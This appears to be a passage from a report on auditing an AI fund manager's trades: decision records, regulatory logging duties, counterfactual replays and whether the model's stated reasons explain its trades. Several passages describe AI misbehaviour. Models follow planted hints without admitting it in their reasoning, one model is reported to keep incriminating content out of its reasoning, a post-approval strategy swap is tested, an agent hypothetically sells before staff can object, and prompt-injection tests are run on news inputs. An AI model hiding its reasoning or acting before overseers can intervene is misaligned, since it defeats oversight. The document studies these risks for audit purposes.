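A risk check can change a decision as well as stop it. In TradeArena, the risk layer can cut a proposed position to a permitted size before the order goes out. Suppose the manager had asked to sell the whole bank holding and the 70% limit had reduced the sale. The fund would have kept 0.9% of its portfolio in the bank, and someone who saw only the order would think the manager had been more cautious than it was. The record should therefore include the proposal, the rule and its version, the result of the check, and the order that left the fund.

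The record should also show that the order sent was the order checked. Mao and colleagues replaced 14 strategies after an automated reviewer had approved them. A check that compared hashes of the approved and final files stopped all 14, and without it all 14 went through. The replacement only added a comment to the code, so this tested whether the system detected any change, not whether it could identify a harmful one. A fund could do the same by storing a hash of the approved order and comparing it with a hash of the order sent to the broker.

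Some checks happen outside the fund. ESMA expects investment firms to limit the size of both the parent order and the running total of its child orders, so that a slicing program stuck in a loop cannot keep trading. In the bank sale, the broker runs the second check, so the auditor would need to get its results from the broker. According to Macfarlanes' *Algorithmic trading and artificial intelligence*, a law firm's summary of the same briefing, firms setting these limits should also consider whether their trading signals come from non-deterministic technology. This gives the fund a reason to keep the analysis behind the 70% limit as well as the limit, because a sampled manager may occasionally propose a cut that never came up in testing.

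ESMA distinguishes hard blocks, which a trader cannot override, from soft blocks, which a trader can. The record should include each override, with the person's name, the time and the reason. For an approval, it should also show what was on the screen and how long the person looked at it, because someone who approved the bank sale after three seconds hardly made the decision. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logs of inputs, outputs, tool calls and versions are not enough for work shared between people and AI, because many serious failures come from unclear delegation or poor oversight.

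### Linking the decision to its orders

The CAT's record of the sale begins with order P1 at the broker, and the fund's record ends with decision 412, so someone has to connect the two. The simplest method is for the fund to put its decision number in the reference it sends with the order and save the broker's number when the broker replies. An auditor can then trace a trade on the exchange back to child order C1, parent order P1, decision 412 and the 40 model calls behind it.

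One decision can produce several parent orders if the fund uses several brokers, and one parent order can combine several decisions. For example, the manager might decide to sell 20 million shares and a minute later to buy 2 million for a different reason, and the software might send a single order to sell 18 million. The recorded link between decisions and orders then needs to include share quantities as well as identification numbers. Otherwise, the auditor will look for a decision to sell 18 million shares and find none.

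### Decisions not to trade

A public fund can lose more by keeping shares in a failing bank than by selling shares in a sound one. But when the manager reviews the bank and decides to keep its shares, it places no order, so the CAT, the European transaction reports and the broker's files contain no record of the decision.

Records of decisions not to trade also help the auditor interpret the sales. Suppose the manager received 50 credit warnings about banks in six months, sold after five of them and held after 45. If the fund stored only the decisions that led to trades, every warning on file would be followed by a sale, and the manager would seem to sell whenever it received one. With all 50 records, the auditor can see that it sold after 10% of the warnings and can ask what was different about those five.

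The fund should record a decision each time the software prompts the manager for one, whatever the manager decides. It should also record any scheduled review that fails to start. Otherwise the auditor cannot tell whether the manager chose to keep its position in the bank or never reviewed it.

### Does it matter how the fund arranges the files?

Mao and colleagues also tested whether an auditor could use the records QuantHarness produced. They took 44 records from 30 strategy-building tasks and asked a language model, GPT-5.5, to act as the auditor. For each record, it had to find 12 or 13 specified pieces of evidence, such as the test report and the approved code, and return the exact location and hash of each. It also had to find the inputs for a replay. The researchers gave it the records in three forms:

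| What the auditor received | Evidence found | Runs replayed |
|---|---|---|
| Files organised by stage, with links and an index | 100.0% | 44 of 44 |
| The same files with numbers for names and no links | 43.2% | 0 of 44 |
| Final outputs only | 27.6% | 0 of 44 |

A limit on lookups complicates the comparison between the first two rows. The auditor could make only twelve lookups per record, and only the organised version let it fetch several kinds of evidence in one lookup. The full task called for 21 or 22 different items, so an auditor that had to open them one at a time could not have finished, however well it searched. A person with a week to spend on the unorganised files would probably find much more than 43.2%.

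The third row is more robust, because searching cannot recover files that the fund did not keep. An auditor who had only the final order for the bank sale would have the same problem.

The study also uses "replayed" in a limited sense. The software reran the checks and the backtest, a trial of the strategy on past prices, and confirmed that the outcome and the approved files matched the original. It reused the automated reviewer's saved recommendation instead of running that model again. The trades and financial results did not have to be identical. The study therefore shows that good records let an auditor rerun the ordinary software around a model. It covers only developing strategies with one auditor model, so it offers no direct evidence about live decisions like the one at 10:14.

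Still, when a fund writes the record, it can easily give every item a decision number, a stage and links to the items before and after it. Adding those links six months later would be slow and might require guesswork.

### What present rules require

US rules on record-keeping focus on orders. SEC Rule 17a-3 requires brokers to record each order's terms, account and times, and the people who took or entered it. Rule 17a-4 requires them to keep these records for three years. Rule 204-2 requires investment advisers to record each order they give, including who recommended the trade and who placed it, and to keep the record for five years. An adviser with an AI manager could name the employee in charge of the system in this record. An auditor would then know who was responsible but not what the system had read. A public fund that invests its own money is normally neither a broker nor an adviser,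 so these rules would cover its broker and any outside manager it hired.

FINRA's *GenAI*, a chapter of its 2026 oversight report, comes closer to describing a decision record. It suggests that brokers consider storing logs of prompts and outputs, tracking which model version they used and when, and working out how to track AI agents' actions and decisions. It also warns that an agent's many steps of reasoning can make outcomes hard to trace. In Ruppert's *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, a FINRA executive says that brokers are starting to explore agents that devise strategies and execute trades, among other types. A disclaimer there states that the publication creates no new requirements.

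*FINRA's 2026 Oversight Report Signals a Supervisory Reckoning for Autonomous AI*, from the law firm Snell & Wilmer, recommends that firms go further by logging intermediate tool calls, data requests and decision pathways, and treating the logs as records under Rule 17a-4. This is prudent, but a broker that stored only its orders and final outputs could reasonably argue that no rule lists the other items.

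The EU AI Act's logging duty doesn't cover AI-based algorithmic trading. The duty, set out in *Article 12*, requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, and it will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III. ESMA states that AI-based algorithmic trading is currently outside the high-risk category, so an investment firm's duties remain those of MiFID II and RTS 6, which cover orders, tests and software changes. The high-risk category is subject to annual review, so this could change.

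ESMA expects firms to be able to explain how AI affects their algorithms' decisions and to cover AI in their yearly self-assessment. A firm could hardly explain a past decision without some record of it, but ESMA's briefing is not binding and does not list the fields such a record should contain.

High-risk status would give the auditor only limited help. Article 12 describes the purposes of the logs, such as identifying risks and monitoring the system in use, but sets out minimum contents only for remote biometric identification. A trading firm might therefore argue that it can log errors, version changes and orders but leave out the prompt behind each order. Under Article 19, which Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* reproduces, the provider of a high-risk system must keep its logs for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. The auditor of the bank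 sale starts work six months after the event, when the provider may already be free to delete the logs.

Technical standards may eventually supply more detail. ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard on AI logging, will set common requirements and a structure for logged events, according to StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence*. Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, reported in June that the standard had reached its final draft and that a European companion, prEN 18229-1, had gone out for comment. The companion draft, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), includes a section on continually reassessing which events to log, which would suit a manager that edits its own instructions. The draft is not specific to any sector, so it is unlikely to define how a decision connects to parent and child orders. iTeh Standards' *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* lists June 2027 as the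 publication date for the European version of ISO/IEC 24970.

Therefore, no current rule would require the fund to keep the whole record described in the table. The law that governs the fund, or its contracts with managers and vendors, would have to require it.

### How much storage would this take?

Suppose the manager makes 2,000 decisions a day, including decisions not to trade, with 40 model calls each. Suppose also that the input and output of a call average 0.8 megabytes (MB), which is roughly 200,000 tokens of English text. The daily total is:

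2,000 × 40 × 0.8 MB = 64,000 MB, or 64 gigabytes (GB)

Over 250 trading days, that makes 16 terabytes (TB). Daily copies of a 2 TB model would add 500 TB, about 30 times as much as the decisions take up.

Most of the data in both totals is repeated. An agent usually resends its earlier text with each call and adds a little. If 90% of each call repeats the one before, the fund can store the first call in full and then only the new text. This takes 3.92 MB per decision instead of 32 MB. The fund must also record how the pieces fit together, so that the auditor can rebuild each input exactly. It needs a new copy of the model only when the weights change, and a daily hash can confirm that they have not.

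| What the fund stores | Calculation | Per year |
|---|---|---|
| Every model call in full | 64 GB × 250 days | 16 TB |
| Model calls with repeated text stored once | 7.84 GB × 250 days | About 2 TB |
| The model, copied every day | 2 TB × 250 days | 500 TB |
| The model, copied after monthly updates | 2 TB × 12 | 24 TB |

A fund of this size could afford even the wasteful method of storing a copy of the model every day. At an assumed price of $20 per terabyte a month, five years of daily copies would fill 2,500 TB and cost $600,000 a year to keep, or about 0.001% of the fund's $50 billion. Keeping five years of complete model calls would cost about $19,000 a year. These sums exclude backups and complete market data feeds. The feeds could be much larger, but the fund needs to store only the prices that the manager or its tools used.

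### What can the fund discard, and when?

The stronger reasons to discard material are legal. News and data suppliers may forbid customers to archive full copies, and some inputs may contain personal data. Before an AI manager starts trading, the fund should negotiate the right to keep the manager's inputs, since a missing news article could make it impossible to replay a decision.

The fund can delete duplicates once it has checked the remaining copy against its hash. It can keep only a sample of technical measurements, such as processor load. But if the fund runs its own model, it should keep the batch size for every call, because batch size can affect the reply.

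Sampling the decisions themselves is riskier. If the fund kept a random tenth of its decision records, there would be a 90% chance that the bank sale was not among them. A fund that had to economise could keep full records of every decision that led to an order and a random tenth of those that did not, with a short entry for each of the rest. If the sample contained seven decisions to keep an investment in a bank after a warning, the fund could estimate that the manager had made about 70 such decisions. The software should draw the sample before anyone knows how the investments turn out, so that neither staff nor the manager can leave out decisions that went badly.

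A fund should keep the record of each decision to buy, hold or sell an investment for at least five years, the period for European order records, counted from the day it sells the last of the holding. If the five years ran from the purchase, a fund whose AI manager bought a bank's shares in 2027 could delete the record in 2032. If the bank collapsed in 2034 while the fund still held the shares, the fund would no longer have the record of why it bought them. The fund should keep the model versions behind these decisions for the same period, and suspend all deletion once an auditor or regulator opens an inquiry.

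## What can repeated replays show about a past decision?

With a complete decision record and the original system, the auditor can rerun the 10:14 decision as often as the budget allows. The same inputs could have produced different decisions, so the auditor can use the replays to check whether the sale was typical.

### Was the sale typical?

Suppose the auditor runs the recorded inputs 20 times at the original settings, and the manager sells in 6 runs. The observed rate is 30%, but another 20 runs might produce 4 sales or 9. A 95% confidence interval gives the range of true rates that fit the result, using a method that captures the true rate in about 95% of such experiments. The Wilson interval is a good choice for proportions:

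[p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed rate, n is the number of runs, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. For 6 sales in 20 runs, the interval is about 15% to 52%. The sale was therefore not a rare outcome, but the auditor cannot say whether the manager would usually have held. If 400 runs gave the same 30%, the interval would narrow to 26%–35%.

The simpler textbook formula fails on small samples. If the manager sells in none of 20 runs, it gives an interval of zero width, as if the manager could never sell, while the Wilson interval runs from 0% to 16%. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) found that the simpler formula's 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time in simulations with 100 results. They recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals.

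The runs must also be independent. To save money, the auditor might generate ten versions of the 9:30 news summary and run the rest of the decision 20 times from each, producing 200 decisions. If the summary largely determines the outcome, those 200 decisions provide little more information than ten independent runs would.

Suppose the manager sells in none of 300 runs. If the true rate were 1%, the chance of seeing no sale would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so the true rate is probably below about 1%. Either the original sale was a very rare decision, or the replay differs from the original, perhaps because a stored note is missing. To tell which, the auditor can replay some ordinary decisions from the same week. If those also fail to recur, the replay is probably faulty.

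Whether a rate is low depends on the model. Barton and colleagues ran 280 trading cases three times each, without the option of doing nothing. Claude Fable 5 changed its choice in 35% of cases, and two Qwen models changed theirs in 90% to 95%. The changed choices performed no worse than the stable ones. If a model varies as much as the Qwen models, a sale that recurs in 30% of runs might be the manager's most common decision.

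### How much did the credit warning matter?

Suppose a counterfactual replay consists of 200 runs with the credit warning and 200 without it. The manager sells in 150 of the first group (75%) and 90 of the second (45%). The margin of error on the difference is:

1.96 × √(0.75 × 0.25 / 200 + 0.45 × 0.55 / 200) ≈ 0.09

The warning therefore raised the chance of a sale by 30 percentage points, give or take about 9. If the runs differed in nothing else, this is strong evidence that the warning influenced the manager. The manager also had other reasons to sell, since it sold in almost half the runs without the warning.

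The auditor first has to decide what "without the warning" means. The software could delete the warning, deliver it an hour later or replace it with a correct one, and each might give a different result. Dawid, Musio and Fienberg (2013), in *From Statistical Evidence to Evidence of Causality*, point out that this choice can be as much about policy as science. Tobacco companies facing claims for public health costs could argue that smokers save money by dying early. Courts have usually refused to hear this defence and compared the real costs with those of a population that lives just as long but smokes less. If the complaint about the bank sale is that the warning was false, the right comparison is a replay with a correct warning.

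If the auditor removed the warning but left text written under its influence, the replays would understate the warning's effect. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint towards a wrong answer. They then moved parts of its reasoning, which never mentioned the hint, into a prompt without the hint. The reasoning still made the model more likely to choose the wrong answer, and the effect usually grew as they moved more sentences. If the manager wrote notes after reading the warning at 10:11, the auditor has to remove those notes too and let the manager write new ones.

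Everything before 10:11 can stay the same in both groups, which reduces noise. *Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy* (2026) describes this method in an experiment with AI players in a game of hidden roles. The researchers changed how one player spoke, reused all model calls from before the change, and generated new ones afterwards. They also replayed each player's day twice without any change to measure how much the game varied on its own.

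It is harder to find the step at which the manager in effect decided to sell. If the auditor redraws the 9:30 summary and lets the manager continue, every later step is also redrawn, so even an unimportant early step can seem to matter. Shah therefore looks for the latest step at which a new draw still changes the outcome by more than sampling error.

Some inputs matter only in combination. Suppose the manager sells in 80% of runs when it has both the credit warning and the note that the bank once hid losses, and never otherwise. Removing either input lowers the rate by 80 percentage points, so the two effects add up to 160 points, even though removing both lowers the rate by only 80. The Shapley value, a method from game theory, averages each input's effect over every order in which the auditor could add the inputs, which gives each one 40 points here. Shah tested the method on a simulated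 failure that needed two equally important steps, and it gave them almost equal shares, 0.44 and 0.45.

### Did the warning cause this particular sale?

A difference of 30 points describes the manager's tendency. The auditor also wants to know whether the manager, which sold at 10:14 with the warning, would have held without it. Dawid and colleagues illustrate the difference with a woman who takes an aspirin and loses her headache. A perfect clinical trial could show how much aspirin raises the chance of recovery, but not whether she would have recovered without it.

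Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, derive limits on the answer. If P₁ is the sale rate with the warning and P₀ the rate without it, the chance that the warning was necessary for the sale lies between:

(P₁ − P₀) / P₁ and min(P₁, 1 − P₀) / P₁

For rates of 75% and 45%, the limits are 40% and 73%. The table shows where these limits come from, using two extreme possibilities for what the manager would do under each of 100 hypothetical sets of random draws, with and without the warning.

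| What the manager would do | If the warning never prevents a sale | If the warning often prevents a sale |
|---|---|---|
| Sell either way | 45 | 20 |
| Sell only with the warning | 30 | 55 |
| Sell only without the warning | 0 | 25 |
| Hold either way | 25 | 0 |
| Chance that the warning was necessary | 30 of 75, or 40% | 55 of 75, or 73% |

Both columns give 75 sales with the warning and 45 without, so no number of ordinary replays can distinguish them. The second column could be right, because a warning might sometimes lead the manager to search for more news, find something reassuring and keep shares it would otherwise have sold. With only 200 runs in each group, sampling error widens the range further, to roughly 29–85%.

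The auditor can therefore report that the warning made a sale more likely, but not that it probably caused this one. The lower limit on the chance that the warning was necessary for the sale passes 50% only when the warning more than doubles the sale rate. Courts have often used this doubling as a test of legal responsibility. If the manager had sold in 30% of runs without the warning, that limit would have been 60%. Dawid and colleagues add that failing the test does not show that the warning probably wasn't necessary, since the true chance may still be above 50%.

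If the fund kept its program and the seed, the auditor can reuse the original random draws to find out what that program would have done without the warning, but the answer depends on an arbitrary programming choice. Suppose the whole decision came down to one token, "sell" or "hold", and the probability of "sell" was 0.75 with the warning and 0.45 without it. The recorded random number was 0.60. A program that sells when the number is below the probability of "sell" would sell with the warning and hold without it. A program that holds when the number is below the probability of "hold", which is 0.25 with the warning and 0.55 without it, would sell both times. The two programs have identical sale rates, but replaying them gives different answers about whether the warning was necessary for the sale.

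If the fund did not keep the seed, the auditor can estimate the random draws from the output. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) describes a way to infer random noise that fits an observed text and reuse it after a change to the model. *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (2024) uses the same kind of noise and explains its main property, which is that the original token stays unless the change makes it less likely relative to the others. This property is an assumption, though it sounds reasonable. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) notes that the method always raises the probability of the token the model originally chose. In the one-token example, the method would put the chance that the warning was necessary at 40%, the bottom of the range.

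### STEWARD's replays

*Governed Self-Evolution for Autonomous Investing* describes the live deployment of STEWARD, an AI manager designed for replay. STEWARD traded US shares and exchange-traded funds for 102 trading days, from 8 April to 10 September 2026, in a $100,000 paper account, which uses real prices but no real money. Four agents turned news, company filings, economic statistics and market data into structured reports. A Portfolio Manager agent then chose target holdings, and ordinary code calculated the orders. Fixed rules and a Risk Manager agent could each block those orders.

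STEWARD stored the agents' replies, which include their reasoning in required fields, and the complete input for 95% of the calls. It also logged each proposed change to its own prompts and the reason for accepting or rejecting it. To test a change, the developers ran recorded inputs through the old and new prompts and compared the decisions. They also ran the unchanged prompt twice on the same inputs. The typical holding differed by 1.8 percentage points between those two runs, so a smaller difference between the old and new prompts is weak evidence that the change had an effect.

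At the end of each quarter, an agent reviewed STEWARD's record and proposed new instructions. In its first review, it found that 14 of 20 purchases graded as wrong had gone against a strong negative news warning, and proposed treating such warnings as a reason to limit the size of a purchase. STEWARD's code rejected the proposal because it was 282 characters long and the limit was 200. The developers tested it anyway by replaying ten mornings with bad purchases and five others, using 35 model calls. The old prompt still proposed ten of the bad purchases, and the new one left eight of those within one point of the same size. The developers concluded that the instruction had no effect. That is the best reading, but with only ten purchases, the 95% interval for the share that the instruction changed runs from 6% to 51%.

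In the same test, STEWARD proposed only 22 of its 29 original purchases across the 15 mornings when run with the old prompt. Chance may explain why some of the other seven did not recur, and the developers' revisions to the prompt since the original decisions may explain others.

The second review led to a new instruction for the agent that assessed each day's trading. If the same share appeared among its missed opportunities on three or more evenings, the agent was to recommend buying or waiting and name any obstacle. STEWARD applied this instruction. The developers replayed ten evenings that met the condition and four that did not, twice with the instruction and twice without it. On the ten evenings that met the condition, the requested wording appeared in 5 of 20 runs with the instruction and none of 20 without it. It never appeared on the other four evenings.

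The evidence is suggestive rather than strong, because a split that uneven would occur about 5% of the time if the instruction had no effect, and two runs from each evening are not fully independent. The instruction changed the form of the advice more than its content, since the agent named 25 of 64 repeatedly missed shares with it and 26 without it. The developers found a likely cause in the recorded inputs, which did not include how often the agent had missed each share before.

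The developers also tested larger changes. On 20 recorded mornings, they replaced the whole team with a single model that read the raw data. It put 41% of the account into new purchases, compared with 19% for the original design. Removing the shared memory changed almost nothing. The developers suggest that memory matters over weeks, which is plausible, but replays of single mornings cannot test it. They also planted malicious instructions in the Portfolio Manager's recorded news, and the Portfolio Manager followed them in none of 30 runs. The true rate could still be as high as 10%, by the same calculation as for the 300 bank replays.

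A program extracted 254,094 numbers from 750 pieces of STEWARD's recorded reasoning and looked for each in the information the agent had available. It found 96.1% by direct matching, and 99.9% when it also accepted values calculated from other numbers. When the developers paired the reasoning with another day's input, direct matching found only 22%, so the test did not accept every number. Of the 226 unmatched numbers, three appeared to be invented, including a wrong price.

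That result is reassuring about copying and arithmetic but less informative about decisions, because 92% of the numbers came from the agent that rated share prices and only 3% from the Portfolio Manager. The program also accepted numbers that appeared elsewhere in the agent's own output, so an invented number could pass if the agent had used it twice. Even a number that was in the input may not have affected the trade.

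STEWARD's logged model calls cost $455, or less than $5 a trading day, although the developers only began logging the cost of each call in May. The two prompt tests cost about $17 and $16, and the test with malicious instructions cost $19. At roughly 40 cents a call, 400 replays of the bank decision, with 40 calls each, would cost about $6,400, which is very little for an inquiry into a $1 billion sale.

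The results come from one system, STEWARD, in one rising market. STEWARD gained 5.0% while a fund tracking the S&P 500 gained 12.4%, but STEWARD's developers accept that replays of 14 to 20 inputs cannot be used to rank designs by return. STEWARD traded in a paper account, where orders never move prices, so its results can't show how selling 20 million shares of a bank would affect the share price.

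### Objections to judging a decision by replay

If the fund had held, other traders would have seen different prices and made different trades. This affects any claim about what the fund would have earned by holding, but not a replay of the 10:14 decision, because the manager's inputs came from before the sale. *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?* (2026), on AI agents that control communication networks, makes the same distinction between how an agent would have acted, which researchers can often study, and how its environment would have responded, which they need a simulator to learn. For trading, that would mean simulating every other trader, and nobody has a reliable way to do this.

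This objection applies most strongly to replays of long periods, because differences build up from trade to trade. Such replays can also go wrong for simpler reasons. In *Inside the Trading Loop*, Jia, Yu and colleagues (2026) reconstructed several months of trading in a paper account, and their replay's return was 25.8 percentage points higher than the account's. Part of the gap came from a period when the account's orders did not execute and from leftover holdings that the replay did not include. The auditor should therefore replay one decision at a time, starting from the recorded holdings.

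**The model's training data may include what happened next.** If the vendor has retired the original model, the auditor may have to use a newer one whose training data covers the bank's later troubles. The newer model might sell for that reason, which would make the original sale look wiser or more typical than it was. Jia and colleagues collected most of their model replies after the dates of the decisions, and they accept that putting the old date in a prompt does not recreate the information a model would have had then. Only using the original version fully solves this problem. Replays with a substitute show how the newer model behaves, which is at best weak evidence about the old one.

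**The manager may ask its tools new questions.** The remedy is again a frozen copy of the databases behind the tools. *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter* (2026) restores the tools to their state just before the step under test, so that both versions of a run start from the same state. Without such a copy, the auditor can still report upper and lower limits on the sale rate. Suppose 20 of the 200 runs without the warning stop at a question that nobody can answer, and 84 of the other 180 end in a sale. Before allowing for sampling error, the sale rate is between 42% and 52%, depending on how the 20 would have ended.

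Live tools are a greater danger because a replay connected to the fund's real order system could sell the shares again. Shah's demonstrations use only imitation tools and exclude real ones that have side effects.

**An unlucky sale may still be a fault of design.** The manager may sell in only 2% of replays, but people at the fund chose a system that sells at that rate. If 100 similar decisions come up in a year, they should expect about two such sales. Losses that might look like bad luck individually can together point to a choice made at setup. In one of the live trading systems that Barton and colleagues studied, agents with one particular combination of settings held only about 11% of all positions but accounted for 62% of forced closures of losing positions.

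Replay can help the fund choose a remedy. If a bad sale occurs in 2% of runs, requiring two of three independent runs to agree would cut the rate to about 0.1%. If it occurs in 75% of runs, the same rule would raise the rate to 84%, so the fund would have to change the manager's instructions, inputs or limits instead.

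## Do an AI manager's stated reasons explain its trades?

An AI manager's stated reasons usually match its trades, but evidence on trading agents shows that those reasons are often poorly supported. Even a well-supported reason may not have influenced the decision, and an auditor can test whether it did only by experimenting on the manager.

Suppose the manager wrote this beside its 10:14 order: "Credit warning reports rising bad loans. Cut the bank from 3% to 1%." The auditor can put three tests to it:

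- **Match:** does the reason fit the trade the fund made? The fund sold two thirds of the holding, so it does.
- **Support:** did the evidence available at the time bear the reason out? The manager read the warning at 10:11, and the warning did report rising bad loans.
- **Influence:** would the manager have been less likely to sell without the warning?

The auditor replays the decision many times and gets these invented results:

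| Inputs | Runs in which the manager sells |
|---|---|
| Everything in the record | 75% |
| Everything except the credit warning | 74% |
| Everything except the stored note that the bank once hid losses | 20% |

The stated reason passes the tests of match and support but fails the test of influence. The manager sold because of the note, which it never mentioned. If the auditor had skipped the replays, the fund might have spent money on better credit warnings while the note kept causing sales.

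A stated reason can also be factually wrong and still explain the trade. If the manager misread the bank's bad loans as 9% instead of 6% and sold because of that mistake, the bank's figures don't support its explanation, but the explanation correctly identifies the cause of the sale.

### What AStockArena checked

In *AStockArena*, Liu, Lai and colleagues (2026) ran 13 language models as trading agents in China's share market and audited the models' reports. Each model had a simulated account with 1 million yuan and could trade ten Shanghai-listed stocks. Three times a day on 82 trading days from March to June 2026, every model received the same prices, news and company announcements, decided whether to trade, and filed a report giving its reasons. This produced 3,198 decisions, including those of GPT-5.1, which never traded.

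The audit focused on 1,070 trading points, which are decisions that led to trades the researchers labelled. It used eight checks in three groups:

| Group | Checks | Trading points with a gap |
|---|---|---|
| Execution | A valid report exists; the report, the order and the execution reply each agree with the change in the account | 9% |
| Evidence | Cited facts agree with their sources; the report deals with the important facts available at the time | 67% |
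| Account and continuity | Statements about holdings and profits agree with the account; successive trades in one share make sense together | 20% |

At least one check found a gap at 781 points, or 72.99%. The rate ranged from 52.2% for GPT-5.2 to 91.2% for Claude Haiku 4.5. Of the 781 points, 751 had at least one confirmed failure. At the other 30, the only gaps were checks that the saved records could not settle, for example because a report was missing.

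In one citation failure, a report described forecast profits as already earned. Omissions were more common. A report might cite revenue growth as a reason to buy and leave out a large loss described in the same document. Such a report gives poor support for the trade, though the loss may still have affected the model's decision.

A model could also avoid errors about its account by writing little about it. DeepSeek V3.1 had no gaps on that check, but it made a checkable statement about its account in only 24% of its trades.

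Two of the researchers labelled the evidence, account and continuity checks independently. To guard against hindsight, they listed the important facts for each decision before they saw the model's report or the direction of its trade, and did not use later prices. They gave the same label 95.8% of the time on average, and two outside finance specialists helped settle the disagreements.

Raw agreement can flatter a check that almost everything passes. Cohen's kappa corrects for this, with 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. For the continuity check it was:

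κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.944 − 0.891) / (1 − 0.891) ≈ 0.49

Kappa was about 0.90 and 0.95 for the two evidence checks, so the finding that most trades had weak evidence is much more dependable than the findings on continuity.

### Did the flagged trades lose money?

A model could earn a good return despite frequent gaps. Claude Opus 4.5 had gaps at 68.3% of its trading points and the best return of the 13 models, 10.84%. GPT-5.2 had the lowest gap rate of the 12 models that traded, but it lost 1.43%. Among those 12, the correlation between gap rate and return was about 0.2, too weak to mean much with so few models.

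Liu and colleagues also recalculated each account without the flagged trades, keeping the other trades as far as cash and holdings allowed. Average returns rose by 8.86 percentage points when they removed only the trades flagged for evidence, and by 7.65 points when they removed all flagged trades.

Deleting the flagged trades raised returns, but so did deleting trades at random, so the gain is not proof that bad reasons lead to bad trades. The researchers removed the same number of purchases and sales from each account at random, 1,000 times. For the evidence comparison, this raised returns by 5.32 points on average, with the middle 95% of results between −0.08 and +11.26 points. The gain from deleting the flagged trades lies inside that range. One of three risk-adjusted measures stood out after a correction for multiple comparisons, so there may be a small effect. For Claude Opus 4.5, deleting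 the trades with evidence gaps cut the return from 10.84% to 2.04%.

A newer model, GPT-6 Sol, did better on some checks. Over the same period it made 96 trades with no gaps in execution or account statements, but 41 of them had evidence gaps. Without those 41 trades, its return would have been 38.28% instead of 4.85%. But most of them were sales, and deleting them also prevented 22 later orders, so the higher return comes from a very different portfolio.

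These results come from ten shares, one four-month period and one run per model. The eight checks also cover only match and support, so a model could pass them all with a reason that had no effect on its trade.

*Dissecting AI Trading* (2026) comes somewhat closer to showing that stated reasons influence trades. It found that an agent was significantly more likely to be a net buyer in the next period when its written plan favoured buying, and it concluded that the reasoning drives the trades. The association is strong, but a model already inclined to buy would probably write a plan to buy and then buy, so the result is better evidence that plans match trades than that plans cause them.

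### Does written reasoning reveal what drove an answer?

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. To test whether this text mentions what influenced the answer, researchers give a model a multiple-choice question with and without a hint towards one option. If the model chooses that option more often with the hint, the hint has influenced some of its answers, and the researchers can check whether the reasoning mentions it.

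In 2025, Anthropic used planted hints to test reasoning models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. The models often left out what had driven their answers. According to the summary in *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), their reasoning was faithful as little as 25% of the time for some kinds of hint.

Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026), in *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, tested 11 more recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. They gave each model 60 difficult science questions that it could usually answer correctly, and planted a wrong answer in one of two ways. The simple hint stated the answer in a label attached to the question. The complex hint made the model calculate it, for example as the remainder when X + D is divided by 4. If the letters are numbered from A = 0, X is 23 and D is 3, so the remainder is 2 and the hint points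 to option C.

The researchers measured how often a model chose the hinted answer without mentioning the hint, then subtracted how often it chose that answer when given no hint. For simple hints, the result ranged from 3 percentage points for two open-weight models to 38 points for GPT-5.5. For complex hints, it fell to 5 points for GPT-5.5 and was close to zero for most models. Claude Opus 4.8 still followed many complex hints, but it almost always worked through them openly.

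A likely explanation is that models have to write down calculations they cannot do in a single step, though the experiment cannot rule out that they are less willing to follow a hint once they have to reason about it. For the bank sale, either explanation suggests that a long valuation would probably appear in the manager's reasoning, while a simple cue such as "this bank once hid losses" might not.

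The place where the model finds a cue also matters. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, gave 15 open-weight models questions on which people disagree, such as a county's vote on resettling refugees. They added evidence of the user's own view, either in the user's message or in the result of a tool call. Some cues stated the view directly, while others were raw material, such as emails, from which the model had to infer it. The researchers then calculated how often a model adopted the view without writing that it had decided to do so:

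unadmitted adoption = share of answers that follow the cue × (1 − share of those answers whose reasoning admits it)

For example, if half the answers follow the cue and the reasoning mentions this in 60% of those, unadmitted adoption is 0.5 × 0.4, or 20%. This rate was 3 to 21 percentage points higher in all 15 models when the cue came through a tool. The reasoning also mentioned following a cue less often when the model had to infer the view. An AI manager gets most of its news and data through tools, often as raw documents, so its reasoning may be least informative about its most important inputs. However, the questions were about opinions and expertise, and nobody has shown the same gap for trades.

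Asking the models to be open about what influenced them did not reliably help. Gema and colleagues told the models to name the source of each relevant piece of information and explain how it shaped the answer. The gap in openness between cues from tools and cues in user messages narrowed in seven models and widened in four. In four of the seven, it narrowed mainly because the models became less open about cues in the user's message. A fund therefore cannot solve the problem by adding "cite everything that influenced you" to the system prompt.

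The trend among leading models is not encouraging. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model controls its reasoning text better than its predecessor did and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. The overview calls for auditing methods that go beyond the reasoning text.

### Are reasoning logs worth keeping?

A stated reason can be useful even if it is incomplete. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) tested whether a model's explanation of one answer helped other models predict its behaviour. Explanations raised prediction accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, and for the best models they corrected about a third of the wrong predictions. Chains of thought gave the same overall result. Explanations unrelated to how the model decides would be unlikely to help that much.

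The logs can also contain admissions. If the manager wrote at 10:12 that it would sell before the fund's staff could object, the auditor would have strong evidence of a problem, but the absence of such a sentence would be only weak evidence that there was no problem. Davies and Bearman (2026) report in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* that OpenAI has said monitoring its agents' reasoning would probably have caught an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face, had the monitor been running. They describe the incident as arguably the most significant publicly acknowledged case of AI agents acting without permission.

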